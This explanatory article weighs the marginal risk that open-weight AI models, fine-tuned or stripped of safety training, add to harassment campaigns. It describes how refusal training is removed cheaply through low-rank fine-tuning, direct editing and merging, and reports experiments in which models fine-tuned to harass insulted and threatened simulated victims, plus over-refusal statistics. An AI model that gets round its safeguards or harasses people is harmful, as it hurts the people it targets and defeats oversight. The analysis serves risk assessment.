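# Fine-tuned open-weight AI models and targeted harassment campaigns

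## Harassment campaigns and open-weight models

A harassment campaign is repeated, organised abuse of a particular person or small group. Many people may take part, or one person may pose as many. *SoK* (2021), a survey of research on online abuse by Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues, gives Gamergate as an example. Several women with ties to the video game industry received tens of thousands of messages threatening rape and death. Other campaigns have a small core. According to the Reuters Institute's *Anatomy of a hate campaign*, Harald Waxenecker found that a few voices led a smear campaign on X against the Guatemalan journalist José Rubén Zamora and his family.

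AI models that write fluent text or produce realistic pictures can now do part of this work. Most people use hosted models, which are available only through a provider's service, such as ChatGPT, and the provider can log their requests and ban their accounts. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machine and alter it, for example by removing the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. How much that adds to the abuse of particular people depends on what the abusers lacked before, which in turn depends on how a campaign works.

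### How common severe harassment is

According to ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024), 22% of American adults suffered severe harassment on social media in the twelve months before the survey, up from 18% a year earlier. ADL (the Anti-Defamation League), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other bigotry, defines severe harassment as physical threats, sustained harassment, stalking, sexual harassment, doxing (publishing someone's private details) or swatting (a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home). Transgender people reported the highest rate, at 45%. The rate was 31% among disabled people and 19% among non-disabled people. The Jerusalem Post (2024) reported that the polling firm YouGov questioned 2,479 adults in early 2024, with a margin of error of two points for the whole sample. The margin must be much wider for a group as small as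 the transgender respondents.

Severe harassment in this sense is a much broader category than harassment campaigns, since a single threat from a former partner qualifies. Official statistics give a rough idea of how far the number falls when only repeated abuse is counted. In ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), 10.0% of people aged 16 and over had experienced some form of harassment in the past year, online or offline, and 3.5% had experienced it repeatedly. Nobody seems to have a good count of organised campaigns.

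AI's share of the abuse is even harder to determine, because a target often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a message. Incogni, a company that sells data-removal services, and the National Organization for Women surveyed 10,000 American women in January 2026 (Incogni, 2026). About 1% reported AI impersonation, deepfakes or AI-assisted stalking and monitoring. Nearly 10% of the women who had suffered any online abuse, or between 2% and 3% of the whole sample, said that bots or AI had targeted them, though some of them were surely guessing.

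Women in public life report far more such abuse than the general public. Close to one in four women human rights defenders, activists and journalists in a 2025 survey had experienced AI-assisted violence such as deepfake imagery, according to UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists*. The survey had 641 participants in 119 countries, according to Global Issues' *Abuse of women journalists made ‘easier and more damaging’ by AI* (2026). That is five or six people per country, too few to represent everyone in those occupations, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. People can also be in public life without being famous. *Who Is At Risk?* (Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,001 US adults about digital safety, and one of those who felt prominent was a "neighborhood nurse" in a rural community.

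### What a campaign consists of

Thomas and colleagues read more than 150 research papers and news stories and sorted the attacks in them by what each requires. For each attack, they asked whether the attacker wants the target or an audience to see it, and whether it uses media such as text or images. They also asked whether it requires deceiving an audience, deceiving an authority such as a platform or the police, amplification (many people or accounts acting together), or privileged access to information, an account or a device.

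This produced seven classes of attack. Toxic content, which includes bullying, threats and sexual harassment, requires media but none of the four capabilities. Overloading requires amplification. Impersonation relies on deceiving an audience, and false reporting on deceiving an authority. Content leakage, surveillance, and "lockout and control" all require privileged access. The last two, which include phone spyware and hijacked thermostats, are more typical of abusive partners than of campaigns, and the table below omits them.

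The taxonomy predates ChatGPT, and Thomas and colleagues did not mark which attacks a language model could carry out, but their criteria make this fairly easy to work out. The table splits a campaign into eight tasks and lists, for each one, the nearest class in the taxonomy and what text models, image models, and accounts or people contribute.

| Task | Nearest class, and what it requires | Text model | Image model | Accounts or people |
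|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and researching a target | None; preparation for the rest | Can gather and summarise public information | Little use | Usually a person with a grievance or a goal |
| Writing abuse | Toxic content: media only | Can do the whole task | Can add mocking or threatening pictures | One account is enough to deliver it |
| Running inauthentic accounts | None; a tool for other attacks | Can write profiles, posts and replies | Can supply profile pictures | Accounts are indispensable |
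| Flooding | Overloading: amplification | Can supply volume and variety | Little use | Many accounts or many people |
| Impersonation | Impersonation: deceiving an audience | Can imitate a person's writing | Can fake photographs | An account or address that passes for the target's |
| False reporting | False reporting: deceiving an authority | Can write the complaint | Can fake evidence | Accounts to file reports, or someone to make the call |
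| Exposing private information | Content leakage: private information and an audience | Can piece together public records | Little use | Access to whatever is not public |
| Sexual images | Impersonation if synthetic, content leakage if real | Can write captions and threats | Can make the synthetic kind | Someone to spread them |

An inauthentic account is a social media account whose operator hides their identity or pretends to be someone else. Text models are of some use for every task in the table, but writing abuse is the only one that consists mostly of producing text.

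Flooding a target with abuse takes many accounts as well as many messages. A target can block a single account that sends a thousand insults, but if five hundred accounts send two each, the target has to triage hundreds of notifications, which is the harm that Thomas and colleagues describe. A harasser without a crowd of supporters therefore has to open, buy or steal accounts that a platform will tolerate. AI agents, meaning models that operate software as well as write, can now run an account from day to day, which reduces the need for people, but the harasser still has to obtain the accounts.

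Exposing private information has a different bottleneck, which is obtaining the information. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 4,500 doxing incidents, 90% of which revealed a postal address and 60% a phone number. These details are often in public records or old data breaches, and a model that can search will save a harasser some hours. But intimate photographs and private chats can be exposed only if someone has had access to them.

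Thomas and colleagues also distinguish harassment from spam and fraud, which are businesses that defenders can disrupt by cutting off their income. Harassers act out of ideology, disaffection or a wish for control, so they have no revenue to cut off, and a tool does not have to pay for itself for them to use it.

### Hosted models, open-weight models and fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. At that stage it will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe. Developers then add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers have shaped models' behaviour more generally, first with example answers, then by rewarding the answers that human raters preferred, and later by having models learn from a written set of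 principles with fewer human labels.

Researchers often measure the result by refusal rate and attack success rate. The refusal rate is how often a model declines, as a share of requests or conversation turns. The attack success rate is the share of test conversations in which a model produces the harmful behaviour the tester seeks. A model with a low refusal rate can still have a low attack success rate, because it may agree to a request and then do it badly.

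The provider of a hosted model can supplement safety training by filtering requests, keeping records and closing accounts. Publishing the parameters removes most of these defences. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list five properties that distinguish open models: more people can access them, users can customise them far more freely, they run on hardware the user controls, the developer cannot recall released copies, and by default the developer does not see how they are used.

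Each of these has legitimate uses. A hospital can keep patient records in the building, and Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including toxic speech. Some use can also be monitored. Many people run open-weight models on rented servers or through specialist hosting companies, which at least know which model is running. Use is hardest to monitor when the model runs on somebody's own computer.

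Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. Businesses use it to teach a model their own documents or house style. It can also undo safety training with little effort. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that has had its safety training removed or never had any. Some providers of hosted models also sell fine-tuning, but they run it on their own machines and set the terms.

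Adjusting every parameter of a large model takes expensive hardware, because the machine has to store several extra numbers for each parameter it changes. Low-rank fine-tuning avoids this by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small add-on. The parameters are arranged in large grids of numbers called matrices. Suppose one matrix, W, has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Ordinary fine-tuning learns a correction to all one million entries. The low-rank method learns two thin matrices, B with 1,000 rows and 10 columns and A with 10 rows and 1,000 columns, and the altered model uses W + BA in place of W. Together B and A contain 20,000 numbers, 2% of a million, and only those need the extra storage. The method works if the change in behaviour is simple enough to fit into so few numbers, which is often true of changes in tone, style or willingness to comply with requests. The add-on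 is also a small file that is easy to copy and share separately from the model.

*It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) reports that fine-tuning a model takes a few hours on a graphics card that sold for about $1,200, which is within a hobbyist's budget. Running a finished model requires less powerful hardware. A small open-weight model on the researchers' laptop took around 20 seconds to write a 200-word email.

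They worry about impersonation, and name bullying and revenge among the likely motives. In an experiment they describe, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on small samples of individuals' emails, and human judges rated more than half of the resulting messages genuine even after being warned to be suspicious. The harm from such a model comes from its imitation of a particular person, and no one may have deliberately altered its safety training. Image models can be adapted in the same way. A likeness model is an image model, or an add-on to one, that someone has fine-tuned to depict one real person.

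### Marginal risk and the three comparisons

A demonstration that a fine-tuned model can write vile messages proves rather little, because people wrote them long before they had software for it. The important measure is marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what existing means allow. Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step test for marginal risk, drawing on how computer security specialists analyse threats.

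For a flooding campaign, the first step of the test is to identify who is attacking and with what resources, since a resentful former colleague and a state-funded team have different needs. The next two steps establish how much flooding already happens without open models and what protections already exist, such as platform filters, blocking tools and harassment law. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models make the problem worse. The fifth is to judge how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, given that defences also improve, and the sixth is to state the assumptions and uncertainties.

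Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also applied the test themselves to sexual images made of people without their consent, and judged the marginal risk considerable. Photo editing and face-swapping had existed for years, and one Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models made it possible to fine-tune a model to depict a specific person, and once that model was available, people with no particular skill could use it. By contrast, they judged the marginal risk low, as of early 2024, for the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Their seven kinds of misuse included disinformation, scams and child sexual abuse material but not harassment by text, so most of the tasks in the table above had yet to be tested.

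Everything turns on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several, and for harassment three comparisons are worth keeping apart.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with people who have no AI shows what the technology as a whole adds. How much it adds depends on whether writing the messages was the hard part of a harassment campaign, which it plainly was not for a mob of thousands but may have been for one person trying to look like a mob.

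Safeguards on hosted models fail too, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted model would have refused a harasser's request. Iofinova and colleagues asked five models to write a letter in which the sender confesses to stealing cash from a friend's purse. The hosted models ChatGPT and Gemini wrote it, as did the open-weight models Llama and Phi; only Claude did not fully comply. Nothing in such a request shows that the letter's supposed sender is someone other than the user. However, the provider of a hosted model has a record of the request and can close the account, and a harasser with a downloaded model avoids both.

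Comparing a fine-tuned model with the open model as released isolates the effect of fine-tuning, but this is the comparison analysts most easily skip. If the released model refuses one abusive request in ten, removing its safety training only saves a harasser an occasional second attempt, whereas if it refuses nine in ten, removing that training matters a great deal. Fine-tuning can also add abilities that refusal rates don't measure, such as imitating a particular person's prose style or face.

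A large effect in one comparison does not establish a large effect in another. A fine-tuned model might write a thousand times faster than a person and still offer harassers almost nothing beyond what the unmodified model provides. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing new open-weight releases against existing tools and proprietary models, and notes that most evaluations still don't do this systematically. It adds that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, because people continue to fine-tune the model afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete answer would not determine whether to publish a model, since their test does not weigh the added harm against the benefits of open release.

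## How safety training is removed and who supplies the results

A harasser who wants an open-weight model that doesn't refuse can remove its safety training or download a copy from someone who has already removed it. Removal now takes minutes on ordinary equipment, and people who download a copy don't need to know how to remove the training themselves.

### Why refusal is easy to remove

A model acquires most of its abilities, including the ability to imitate abuse, while learning to predict text. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples. It teaches the model to refuse certain requests but leaves those abilities largely intact.

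Researchers have found this separation inside the models. While a model processes a request, it represents what it has read so far as a long list of numbers. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, describes how Arditi and colleagues traced refusal in chat models to a simple pattern in those numbers. When they suppressed the pattern, the models stopped refusing. In newer models, refusal is spread over several patterns, some of them specific to one category of harm.

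Models also represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on harmless data, models refused less often, but their internal activations still showed which requests were harmful. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes restoring refusal in a fine-tuned model by copying the refusal pattern from the original.

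Removing a model's refusals preserves its abilities but adds no new ones. A model that wrote wooden, repetitive insults before the change will still write them afterward. Better writing requires a better starting model or further fine-tuning for that purpose.

People remove refusal in three broad ways. Retraining means fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. Direct editing changes the parameters that produce the refusal pattern. Merging combines the parameters of an uncensored model with those of another model, often to add the uncensored model's compliance to the other model's abilities.

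Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal by accident. In an experiment in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), a small model from Llama, Meta's open-weight family, still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on school maths problems, but only 49.6% after the same procedure with a general set of instructions and answers. A company that adapts a model for customer service may therefore weaken its safety training unintentionally, and some of the weakened models in circulation were made without bad intentions.

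### What removal has cost since 2023

In the best-known early result, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They tested it on 330 instructions in 11 categories that the developers' policies prohibited, and GPT-4 judged the responses. Llama 2, an open-weight model, also lost most of its safety training after at most 100 examples, although its developer had used thousands or millions of examples for that training. OpenAI could inspect the examples and withdraw the altered model, but nobody could do either with a private copy of Llama 2.

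In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, reported using low-rank fine-tuning to reduce refusals in the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion parameters. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. Refusals on a test of 783 harmful questions fell from 744 (95%) to 5 (0.6%). A person read the altered model's answers to check for refusals that the automatic count had missed.

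Lermen and colleagues also found that the model had not become less capable. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on a broad multiple-choice exam and from 82% to 83% on a test of common-sense reasoning. These tests are weak evidence of whether a model can write a message that frightens a particular person. The researchers did not release the altered model or the data.

A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) described removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from a smaller version in five minutes for less than $0.50. The resulting add-on file was under 100 megabytes. The $2.50 figure covers only processor rental, so the real cost fell by less than a factor of eighty from the earlier $200.

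The main change since then is that uncensoring a model takes less skill. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), it required a working knowledge of the model's internals until November 2025, when a free program automated the job. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that the process could take as little as a few minutes, and the head of an AI security company told NPR that a $400 laptop was enough. The site that listed about 600 directly edited models in 2024 has since listed more than 6,000.

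Defences have not kept up. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe attempts to make models unlearn harmful knowledge, and say that other researchers reversed the unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that people have also stripped safety training from closed models through their providers' fine-tuning services, but that stripping it from open-weight models is far cheaper and impossible to undo.

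For harassment, the fall in required skill since 2023 probably matters more than the fall in price. Even $200 is not much to someone with a serious grudge, and many harassers put in time worth far more than that, but few could have carried out the 2023 procedure.

### Ready-made uncensored models

Most people who want an uncensored model don't need to make one. 10a Labs, an AI security company, searched the largest public site for sharing AI models and collected 17,727 entries posted between January 2024 and early March 2026 that looked relevant. It used an AI model, GPT-5, to sort them. About 30% were rejected as false hits, 3,471 were classed as original uncensored models, and 8,164 as compressed copies of such models. The remaining relevant entries were merged models and training datasets. No person checked the sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate, so the totals are best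 read as estimates.

A compressed copy stores each parameter less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. Compression usually makes the answers only slightly worse. Most of the people who make these copies don't remove the safety training themselves. Of at least 1,055 producers, only 24% also redistributed models as compressed copies.

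On average, each original had 2.4 compressed copies. Most producers (61%) published only one model, but three redistributors accounted for 52% of the copies. Deleting an original leaves its copies in place under other accounts, which makes the supply hard to withdraw. One of the three redistributors, along with 936 copies, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs says other copies of these models survive elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

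Uncensored models also spread between platforms. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched five other platforms for the models they had found on the main one and located 3,826 of them, or 33%.

It is less clear how many people use the compressed copies. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, estimated that they drew only 10.1% of downloads, which would make the originals much more important than 10a Labs suggests. But that estimate relies on labels that many entries lack. Sokhansanj also attributes 21.5% of all downloads to a single account, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest redistributor of compressed copies. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless many compressed copies were not labeled as compressed.

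Automation increased the supply of uncensored models. Producers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before the free program appeared, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The program accounted for 54% of the originals in early 2026. At 338 a month, that is roughly 180 made with the program and more than 150 made in other ways. Production would probably have grown without the program, though not nearly as fast.

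Many of the models behind the nearly fourfold increase are near-duplicates, because producers remove the safety training from each popular model soon after its release. The increase therefore doesn't show that use grew at the same rate. A harasser needs only one working model, and plenty were already available in 2024.

10a Labs found better evidence of use in public code, where it identified 1,643 applications that run on, recommend or default to an uncensored model. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began around the time it became much easier to install a model on a home computer, before the removal of safety training was automated. This suggests that inconvenience had held people back more than a shortage of models.

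Some people use uncensored models without installing anything. Of the 1,643 applications, 110 referred to a popular messaging app, where an uncensored model can answer users as a chat bot. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites that offered uncensored models, one with more than 14,000 active users. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned its own uncensored model and sells access for $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A harasser who uses such a service gives up the privacy of a local model. There are also few hosted models to choose from. Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on a large marketplace.

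### Testing the larger count

Lin and colleagues arrived at a much higher number, 11,598 uncensored models, and reported that 25 of them had more than a million downloads each. They started with models they already knew to be uncensored or not, and mapped how 17,104 candidates had descended from one another and from particular training datasets. A program then used these links to infer which of the remaining models were uncensored. It was right almost 99% of the time on the models whose status was already known.

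At least seven of the ten most downloaded models are their developers' own releases, which the headline figure does not show. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million downloads, is a base model from the French company Mistral. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and Mistral released this one with no safety mechanisms to remove. Four others are base models that the research group EleutherAI released before ChatGPT, and two are Mistral's own chat versions of its model.

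These models count as uncensored, but they are poor evidence of a movement to strip safeguards, because students and companies downloaded them for all kinds of ordinary purposes. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies about 179 million in total. The seven Mistral and EleutherAI models account for around 73 million of those, or about 40%.

Compressed copies made up 74.5% of the 11,598 models. Without them, about 2,950 remain, fairly close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted eight months later. Sokhansanj searched for terms associated with removing safeguards, which excluded most mainstream models, and recorded 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 entries. A single popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads.

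| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| Entries counted | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360, including 178 datasets |
| Share compressed or packaged for home computers | 74.5% | At least 53.5% | 66% |
| Includes ordinary base models | Yes, and they dominate downloads | Mostly not | Not by its definition |
| Check on the models' behaviour | 84 uncensored models tested | 20 modified models tested | None |

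Download counts also don't show how many people use a model, because one person may download it every day onto a new rented machine, while another downloads it once and uses that copy for two years. None of the three studies shows how many people use uncensored models, let alone how many use them against someone.

### How willing the altered models are

Two of the studies tested whether the models behave as labeled. Sokhansanj gave 50 prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average and the unmodified with 19.2%. 10a Labs quotes 74.1% from an earlier version of the paper, and the journal published a two-page correction in January 2026, so the approximate size of the gap is more reliable than the exact percentages. Model size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models several times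 larger.

The prompts cover many kinds of content that at least some people consider unsafe. One is a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which Chinese rules on AI content would forbid. A model's compliance with that request is not evidence of whether it would write threats against someone.

Lin and colleagues tested models on 55 prompts in 11 categories and counted how often they answered without a stock refusal phrase. The uncensored models did so 69% of the time and the others 23%. The category closest to written abuse, which combines hate, insults and violence, had a smaller gap than most, 53% against 19%. For privacy violations, which are closer to doxing, the figures were 76% and 32%. The category figures are rough because each category had only five prompts.

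Sokhansanj similarly found that, of all the prompt categories, bias and stereotypes showed the smallest increase in compliance, and suggests this is because the people who modify models care more about removing other refusals. Neither category is harassment of a named person, but if the pattern extends to harassment, models labeled "uncensored" will produce abuse less readily than the label implies.

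Some released models produce hateful text without modification. Münker and Sartori (2026), in *Guardrail Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Language Models*, tested seven open-weight models from Meta, Google and Mistral with prompts designed to get round their safety training, and collected 100 responses from each. They concluded that three of the seven consistently produced harmful content, including Holocaust denial. However, only two models stood out on an automatic scale of hate speech from 0 to 1. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 0.69 and the larger Llama 3.1 model 0.38, while the others scored between 0.16 and 0.29.

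That experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and the text attacked Jews as a group, not a particular person. Still, the result suggests that a harasser who can persuade an ordinary open-weight model to comply gains reliability and convenience from an uncensored one, but may gain little else.

### Why people want uncensored models

Overcautious refusals are a common complaint, with experimental support. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an attempt to make two small models more resistant to manipulation. On the larger one, the success rate of a set of attacks fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but refusals of plainly harmless requests rose from 4.5% to at least 32%. Refusals of harmless requests that resembled attacks rose from about 20% to at least 74%. Developers try to avoid such extremes, but any level of caution will frustrate some legitimate users.

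Those users include novelists writing violent scenes and nurses asking about overdoses. Security researchers need working examples of attacks to test their defences, and moderators who build abuse filters need examples of abuse. NPR quotes a researcher who says police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Lin and colleagues counted 390 models whose descriptions mentioned medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which ordinary models may refuse sensible questions.

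Some people also remove safeguards to undo political censorship. The second most "liked" model on Lin and colleagues' list is a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that an American company retrained to answer questions the Chinese government suppresses. Many people who worry about uncensored models would approve of that one. The developer of the program that automated the removal of safeguards makes a broader argument, telling NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable and that this creates "a stifling intellectual climate".

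The strongest reply is that these needs rarely require a model that never refuses. A hospital could use one that discusses drug doses but declines to write threats. But general-purpose uncensored models are already available for free, while carefully adjusting a model takes work, so people with harmless purposes download the same files as everyone else. It is therefore hard to infer a person's intentions from the download.

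The studies disagree about how much of the visible use is harmful. 10a Labs' classifier labelled 25% of the 1,643 applications explicitly malicious, the other 75% ambiguous and none benign. For the study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals reviewed 229 applications by hand and judged most to be benign and 14, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or sexual stories. The results differ partly because the teams searched for different things and defined malice differently. Most of the applications are also obscure. The 1,643 had about 11,600 "stars" (user bookmarks) in total, an average of seven each.

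### Harassment is missing from the categories

Neither 10a Labs nor Lin and colleagues list harassment as a use. General chatbots are the largest group of applications in 10a Labs' data, at 37%, followed by security tools and document processing at 16% each. Much of the rest is sexual role-play, storytelling and coding tools. 10a Labs' definition of a malicious application includes hacking, fraud, malware and content that exploits the lack of safeguards. That last category could include abuse of a person, but 10a Labs gives no example of it.

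Lin and colleagues sorted models by the functions their developers advertised. Of their ten categories, the closest to targeted harassment is "hateful and insulting speech", which applied to 238 models, about 2% of the total, compared with 3,446 for sexual role-play. The word "harassing" appears in their paper only in an OpenAI usage policy that they gave to the AI grader. They describe one application built to imitate Hitler, which answered 94% of 192 hateful prompts without refusing, whereas two ordinary models answered about 4%. It was built to produce racist speech rather than to harass a particular person, although someone could use it for that.

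There seems to be no sizeable open trade in text tools made for harassment. Demand from hackers and users of sexual role-play has led developers to build and publish specialised software, including 257 security tools in 10a Labs' data alone. If harassers wanted dedicated programs in similar numbers, a search of this size should have found at least a few, but it found none.

This research provides much less evidence about whether people use uncensored models to harass. Lin and colleagues limited their analysis of applications to hacking, malicious code and two kinds of sexual content, so harassment could not have appeared as a category. They also searched three underground forums, where 32 of 16,106 listings concerned uncensored models. But these were hacking forums, and people organising abuse of a journalist or a former partner have little reason to advertise on them. None of the three surveys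 covered image models, where a harasser may well need a specialised model of one person's face.

A harasser who wants text needs only a general chatbot. They can type a request and copy the answer without writing an application or publishing anything, and a model on a home computer leaves no record with a provider. 10a Labs would count the software as an ambiguous chatbot, and only the recipient would see the abuse.

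## Experiments with models made to harass

Private use of an uncensored model leaves almost no trace, so laboratory experiments are the best available evidence of how well such a model harasses. The most direct experiment is the Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark, in which Padhi, Lu and colleagues (*Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, 2025) had AI models play harasser and victim in private-message conversations. They compared a fine-tuned open-weight model with the same model before fine-tuning and with a hosted model. The experiment included no human harassers, so it cannot show what any of these models adds to human effort.

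### How the benchmark works

Padhi and colleagues began with real abusive posts from Twitter and Instagram. A language model reduced each post to a few keywords, expanded them into a scenario with a harasser, a victim and a motive, and wrote a matching conversation, producing 14,284 synthetic conversations in total. The model was a ready-made variant of Llama 3.1, free for anyone to download, and it produced this harassment in bulk before the main experiment began.

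In the main experiment, AI played both a harasser and a victim, who exchanged up to ten messages, starting from an opening line taken from the synthetic conversations. Padhi and colleagues tested the smallest Llama 3.1 model, with 8 billion parameters, and Google's hosted model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

In the simplest condition, the researchers told the harasser model only its role and goal. In another, they also gave it earlier hostile conversation as context, and in two more it had to plan its tactics before each reply. They ran all four conditions on the original models and again on versions they had fine-tuned on harassment conversations. This kind of fine-tuning does more than remove safety training, because the model also learns how to harass from the examples.

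A separate AI model checked each message for refusals and for eight kinds of harassment, including insults, threats, sexual harassment and "flaming" (heated, vulgar argument). An attack counted as successful if at least one of the first five messages contained harassment. The table shows the attack success rate, with the refusal rate in brackets.

| Condition | Original Llama | Fine-tuned Llama | Original Gemini | Fine-tuned Gemini |
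|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 63.8% (10.6%) | 96.9% (1.1%) | 39.4% (24.7%) | 99.4% (5.2%) |
| Hostile context | 64.2% (10.6%) | 96.0% (1.1%) | 99.6% (8.0%) | 94.6% (4.7%) |
| Planning, simpler version | 57.3% (12.6%) | 96.3% (1.4%) | 81.4% (26.1%) | 99.4% (5.7%) |
| Planning, longer version | 61.1% (11.3%) | 95.8% (1.4%) | 98.5% (16.9%) | 99.3% (5.5%) |

Fine-tuning raised Llama's attack success rate from 57.3–64.2% to 95.8–96.9% and cut its refusal rate from 10.6–12.6% to 1.1–1.4%. Judging by the smallest percentages in the detailed results, each condition had about 2,000 conversations, so gaps this large are not due to chance. The paper's abstract gives a refusal rate of 1–2% for both fine-tuned models, but Gemini's is about 5% in the detailed results.

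### What fine-tuning changed

The fine-tuned Llama insulted the victim in 85–88% of conversations, compared with 44–51% for the original. Attacks on race, culture or sexuality rose from 8–9% of conversations to 25–41%, and threats rose from less than 4% to 10–15%. Sexual harassment stayed at around 1% or below in both versions.

Padhi and colleagues suggest that developers have worked harder to suppress sexual and racial abuse than ordinary insults because such abuse carries greater legal and reputational risk. That could explain the original model's behaviour, but not why sexual harassment remained so rare after fine-tuning, when racial abuse rose sharply. Perhaps few of the training conversations contained sexual harassment.

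The results for individual messages are more informative than the totals. The next table shows how often each of the first five messages contained an insult.

| Model and condition | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, hostile context | 41% | 1% | 12% | 3% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned Llama, hostile context | 42% | 4% | 67% | 14% | 68% |
| Original Gemini, role only | 8% | 3% | 13% | 3% | 11% |
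| Original Gemini, hostile context | 48% | 3% | 71% | 10% | 73% |

Padhi and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned Llama escalates, because the share of messages containing insults rose from 42% for the first message to 68% for the fifth, while the original model's share fell from 41% to 13%. But the rates alternate between high and low, which suggests that the judge scored both speakers and that the even-numbered messages here were mostly the victim's. If so, the fine-tuned model's insult rate jumped once, between the first message and the third, and then levelled off.

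The original and fine-tuned versions of Llama also have almost the same rate on the first message, although they differ enormously two messages later. This would make sense if the judge was scoring the opening line that the researchers had supplied. That is an inference, since the paper says the judge scored only the harasser's side, and a few conditions don't fit the pattern. But it matters a great deal for comparing the two versions.

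Most of the original Llama's successes came at the first message. When the model was given only a role to play, its successful conversations turned hostile at message 1.39 on average. Hardly any turned hostile at the second message, so nearly all of those that turned after the first did so at the third or later. If q is the share that turned after the first message, then 1 + 2q ≤ 1.39, so q is at most about 0.2. The other 80% or more, which is about 51% of all conversations, counted as successes from the first message. The same calculation gives 51% to 53% for the other three conditions.

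The results appear to show that the original open-weight model already harassed in most conversations, and that fine-tuning added 32 to 39 percentage points. But if the researchers wrote the first message, the original model harassed far less often than that. In the third and fifth messages, it insulted the victim about one time in eight, while the fine-tuned version did so about two times in three, or roughly five times as often.

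The altered model would help a harasser mainly by keeping up the abuse unattended. It adds much less for someone who wants a single cruel message, because they can ask the original model again with little effort if it declines or writes something mild. When the original model stopped being abusive, it usually did so without refusing. Many of its later messages contained neither a refusal nor an insult, and Padhi and colleagues mention that it sometimes changed the subject.

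### The hosted model without fine-tuning

Gemini's results weaken the case that a harasser needs an open-weight model. When given only a role to play, Gemini harassed in 39.4% of conversations and refused in almost a quarter of messages. It harassed in 99.6% of conversations with hostile context and 98.5% with the longer version of planning, both without fine-tuning. A supplied opening line cannot explain all of this increase, because hostile context also raised the rate of insults in the fifth message from 11% to 73%.

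The same context made almost no difference to Llama. The reason isn't clear from the experiment, though a more capable model may be better at continuing in the style of what it has just read. Under those two conditions, the original Gemini also threatened the victim in 43% and 49% of conversations, about three times the highest rate for the fine-tuned Llama.

Gemini's refusal rate was a poor indicator of how often it harassed. With the simpler version of planning, it refused slightly more often than with a role alone, but it harassed in twice as many conversations. This is possible because a model can refuse one message and write an insult in the next, and a single insult counts as a successful attack.

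Fine-tuning raised Gemini's rate from 39.4% to 99.4% when the model was given only a role to play. The abstract reports a much smaller difference, 99.33% with fine-tuning and 98.46% without, because its figures come from the longer planning condition. Gemini's parameters are not public, so the researchers had to fine-tune it through Google's own service, much as Qi and colleagues had done with OpenAI's two years earlier.

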